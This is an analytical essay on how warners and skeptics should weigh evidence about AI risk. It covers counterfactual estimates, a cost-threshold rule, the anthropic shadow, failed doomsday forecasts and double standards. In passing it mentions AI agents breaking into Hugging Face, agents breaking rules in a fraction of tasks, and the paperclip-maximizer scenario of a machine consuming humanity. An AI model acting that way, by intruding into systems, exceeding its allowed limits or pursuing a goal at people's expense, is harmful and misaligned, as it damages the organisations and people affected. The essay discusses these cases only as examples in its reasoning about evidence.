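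An explanation that credits prevention is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can rerun the 2024 elections without the warnings, so warners have to rely on comparisons. Suppose 100 cities adopt a precaution against some kind of fraud and 100 similar cities do not. Cases fall from 80 to 20 in the first group and from 80 to 60 in the second. Since cases fell by 20 without the precaution, the best estimate of its effect is a reduction of 40 cases rather than 60. This estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and it requires a count of cases from before the precaution was adopted.

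Skeptics also sometimes make claims about what would have happened otherwise, such as that a model would have failed without practice on similar puzzles. In principle, a company could settle this by training a second model without the practice, but that would be expensive, and outsiders could not do it. So the difference between skeptics and warners is one of degree. Warners have a stronger reason to measure things early because they cannot go back and count what they missed, whereas skeptics can often run a forgotten test later.

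### Words and facts

Simon and Hofstadter agreed on what Deep Blue did but disagreed about whether it was thinking. They could have ended the dispute by defining "thinking". Two people who agree on everything that happened in the 2024 elections may also disagree about whether warnings prevented harm, but at least one of them is wrong about a fact, so they can't settle the dispute by defining their terms.

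This lets capability skeptics say honestly that they meant something else by "intelligence", a way out that warners lack. Alexander thinks Pinker uses it too freely. Pinker had objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to superintelligence, because every system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answered with a joke paper from 2017, which argued that machines could never be larger than humans because size is not a single quantity either: a snake is long but not tall. Yet a cruise ship, he pointed out, is plainly bigger than a person. In his view, all words are vague at the margins and still useful in extreme cases.

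Whether the joke works against Pinker depends on whether abilities increase together. A cruise ship is longer, taller and heavier than a person, but Deep Blue exceeded people only at chess. Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the differences in AI models' test scores. That is a good reason to think "more intelligent" means something when applied to these models. But companies try to improve each new model on every test customers look at, so the scores might rise together even if the abilities were mostly unrelated. The study also compares models only with one another, so an ability they all lack would not appear in it.

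Some skeptical claims contain no ambiguous terms, so they can be checked without a theory of intelligence. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 could not give the number of trophies on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would manage it and, by his account, Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 gave the right answer.

### The cost of being wrong

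Wrongly dismissing a warning may leave people unprotected, while wrongly denying that a chess program thinks does little damage. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, distinguishes conservative predictions from conservative decisions. It mentions that early in the COVID-19 pandemic many people, including epidemiologists, said that evidence for masks was lacking, but did not suggest wearing them anyway. Their claim was cautious, but they did not guard against the possibility that masks worked.

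A simple rule shows how the two kinds of caution fit together. If a precaution costs C and would avert a loss L that otherwise has probability p, it is worth taking when

p > C / L.

If the loss is 50 times as large as the cost, the threshold is 2 percent. In the earlier probability example, the warner went from 50 percent to 39 percent after a quiet year. That is still far above the threshold, so the warner can admit to being less worried and ask for the same precautions.

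The harm an error would cause affects what people should do, but not how likely a quiet year was. A warner who refuses to lower the estimate because the stakes are high has counted the stakes twice, first in the probability and again in the decision. This also harms the audience, because a hospital and a software company face different consequences from an error, and each needs an honest probability to make its own decision.

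False alarms also do harm. In *The contagion of fear* (The Observation Deck, 2026), an engineer recalls that as a student he and some friends announced in a crowded computer lab that a virus was spreading and everyone must eject their disks. People tore out cables, screamed and ran from the room. The prank was malicious and most warners are sincere, but the panic would have been just as bad if he had believed what he said.

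When L is human extinction, the threshold is so low that almost any probability exceeds it, and the rule can be used to justify opposite policies. One person wants to halt AI because it might kill everyone, and another wants to speed it up because it might stop a pandemic that would kill everyone. Since both can point to an enormous loss, they have to settle the disagreement by comparing the evidence for each danger.

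### What survival shows

Extinction is also unusual in that nobody would be left to notice it. Mowshowitz titled a section of his post on the Riemann proof "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You". Philosophers discuss a general argument for a similar conclusion, called the anthropic shadow. We could never find in our own past an event that had wiped out all life. Some authors infer that history makes such events look rarer than they are, much as interviews with old soldiers make war look safer than it is.

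Someone might consider two theories equally likely. In the first, AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone each year, and in the second it has none. If the first theory is true, humanity's chance of surviving for ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If people do survive that long, ordinary reasoning lowers the probability of the first theory from 50 percent to 0.35 / 1.35, or about 26 percent. A believer in the anthropic shadow objects that anyone able to ask the question will be alive whichever theory is true, so survival is no evidence and the probability should stay at 50 percent.

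Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that this effect biases estimates of catastrophic risk. An example from the philosopher John Leslie helps show why. A large firing squad shoots at a prisoner and every marksman misses. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but his survival still needs explaining, and the marksmen probably meant to miss. People waiting to see what AI does are in the same position, since they are already alive and can write down what they expect. If a theory gives them only a 35 percent chance of reaching 2036 and they reach it, that counts against the theory.

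Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence against the warnings, because most warners did not expect to be dead by 2026. It would be equally weak for an observer on another planet, so the weakness does not come from the fact that only survivors can examine the evidence.

Survival is more informative when forecasts have nearer dates. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who said in November 2026 that there was perhaps a 20 percent chance that within a year AI would prevent people from living normally. He included wars and released bioweapons as well as death, so in many of these cases survivors could confirm that he was right. If a skeptic says 1 percent and the year passes normally, someone who trusted them equally should move to 55 percent (0.99 / 1.79) in favor of the skeptic. After three such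 forecasts and three normal years, the figure would be about 65 percent.

A doomsday theory can also be proved wrong before the date it predicts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues calculated in the journal Science that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports on a conference held in Vienna to mark the day. Von Foerster's formula had failed well before then. It implied nearly 7 billion people in 2000 and about 27 billion in 2020, but the real numbers were about 6 billion and 8 billion. Warners who expect AI to kill everyone could offer similar checks by saying how much they expect smaller AI accidents to increase in each year before that happens.

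### Danger without a verdict on intelligence

Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* mocks the idea that "Autocorrect" will exterminate humanity, arguing that even a very large database of vocabulary cannot turn into a mind. Even if that is true of every language model, the models could still do harm. Hugging Face had to make the same repairs whether or not the agents that broke into it had minds. An ordinary computer virus can shut down a hospital without having a mind.

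Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that warners have long said a machine could kill people without malice. Their usual example is an imagined machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up everything, including us, to make more. The example shows how a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone, but it isn't evidence that a real system will behave this way.

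Defector also points out that most people at AI companies who predict doom keep working there. That is a fair reason to question their sincerity, but their predictions could still be right.

It is also a mistake to infer danger from ability. Deep Blue was the best chess player in the world and posed no threat to anyone. How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do, what people have connected it to and what it ends up pursuing. The Riemann proof is evidence about the first but provides almost none about the other two.

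### Inflated standards and selective ones

In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for a bias in research on animal minds, and he later applied it to AI. The word combines "anthropocentrism" with "confabulation", the invention of false memories or explanations that one sincerely believes. Researchers with this bias take human performance as the standard for a mental ability and exaggerate how well people perform. Papert had made the same complaint about Dreyfus, but Buckner adds a cause. People can't observe most of their own thinking, so they fill the gaps with a flattering story in which they reason carefully from good evidence, and then judge machines against that story. The remedy is to give people the same test under the same conditions, as ARC Prize did when it timed ordinary players.

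Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* accepts the Riemann proof and then calls physics "AI-proof" at some level, because only experiments can decide between several possible theories. This is a genuine reason, and it predates AI. But human theorists need experiments too. Einstein could not confirm by reasoning alone that the sun bends starlight, and had to wait for astronomers to measure it in 1919. The need for experiments limits human and AI theorists alike, so a physicist who used it to rank human theorists above AI would be guilty of anthropofabulation.

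Warners can make the same mistake by comparing an AI agent with a perfect employee. An agent that breaks a rule in one task out of a thousand is less alarming if human staff break it just as often. The comparison should also account for scale, since a company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once.

Alexander's 2014 essay "Beware Isolated Demands for Rigor" describes a related fault, in which someone applies a strict standard of evidence only to claims they dislike. The standard itself may be sensible, so one can find the fault only by comparing the person's argument with what else they accept.

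Shendruk, for example, objects that data do not support "p(doom)", the industry's nickname for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. She is right that there is no record of earlier civilizations that built AI from which to calculate a rate. But there are no data to support 0.1 percent or zero either. Her objection is fair if she rejects all such numbers, but it becomes an isolated demand when a reader uses it to reject 10 percent and then carries on as though the answer were zero. By the rule about costs, a government that turns down a precaution with a threshold of 2 percent is acting as if the probability were below 2 percent, even if it refuses to name a number.

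Some warners want developers to prove that a system is safe, but accept a thought experiment as evidence that it is dangerous. They can defend the demand for proof by pointing to the harm a mistake could do, just as we demand more evidence before approving a drug than before investigating it. That defense applies to the decision to release the system, but it doesn't make the thought experiment better evidence.

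### Exchanging the sides

One way to find a double standard is to swap the sides in an argument, keep its form, and ask whether you would still accept it.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on prediction, provides an example of leniency toward skeptics. The Irish Times reports two estimates she discusses. Nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5 percent probability that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. In another study, 89 superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by the end of this century at 0.38 percent. Véliz concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", but she also writes that the superforecasters are "probably closer" to the truth.

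If a warner wrote that nobody has a clue, but that the group who said 30 percent is probably closer, most readers would immediately ask how the warner knows. They should ask Véliz the same question. She could cite superforecasters' good record, but that would concede that forecasts do tell us something, and their record on AI includes the 2.3 percent chance they gave AI of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The estimates also cover different periods and different disasters, so some of the gap between them does not reflect disagreement.

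The headline of the Hindustan Times article on the Vienna conference is lenient toward warners, since it says that doomsday predictions have value even if they are wrong. The same is true of some skeptical predictions about AI. The trophy puzzle gave developers a specific failure to fix and everyone else a way to measure progress, so Pinker's mistaken guess about it was at least easy to check. Yet few people would excuse a skeptic's mistake for that reason, and they should not excuse von Foerster's either. A mistaken forecast may prompt useful work, but it should still lower our trust in the method behind it. It may also lead to harm, as when fear of overpopulation helped justify forced sterilizations in India in the 1970s.

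An argument can fail this test for a good reason if the two sides differ in a relevant way. Whoever makes the argument then has to name the difference and show that it matters. For example, higher stakes can justify taking a precaution, but they have no bearing on whether a forecast came true.

### Responsible skepticism

Williams tries to hold the skeptical side to standards of this kind. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three expectations. The first is that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. The third is that those systems will transform the world almost at once, whereas electricity took decades to do so.

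A responsible skeptic, as he defines the term, doubts this without denying how fast AI has improved. Such a skeptic doesn't dismiss present systems as fancy autocomplete, claim that AI can't do things it already does or is clearly about to do, confidently announce that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on some mystery that no machine could reproduce. The definition excludes Defector's remark about Autocorrect, but it is less clear whom it includes. Williams counts Pinker among the responsible skeptics, but Alexander accuses Pinker of repeatedly underrating what AI was about to do, which the definition forbids, so a person's record is a better guide than their tone to whether they qualify.

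Williams's most general reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This becomes an isolated demand for rigor only if no evidence could ever satisfy it. Someone who gives a claim a 1 percent chance, then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, should move to about 17 percent (0.2 / 1.19). A skeptic who stays at 1 percent has stopped applying the principle. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 would also have sounded extraordinary a year earlier.

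Williams sees two limits to his own position. He knows of no decisive argument against the believers in imminent superintelligence, so skeptics have to allow that the believers might be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. That agrees with the rule about costs, because a society can prepare for something that most of its members don't expect. He also says that the best skeptical arguments concern only the speed and scale of change, not its direction. They suggest that AI will improve itself more slowly and change the world more gradually than the believers think.

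Being right about the direction of AI progress is too easy. Someone who predicted superintelligence within two years was right about the direction even if chatbots improved only slightly, and a skeptic who replies only "more slowly than that" will be right about almost anything. Both need to give a rate. Williams reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. Over two years, tasks would become about 11 times as long at the older rate, and 64 times as long if they doubled every four months. A skeptic who expects the older rate to return can therefore make a prediction now that could be proven wrong by the end of 2028.
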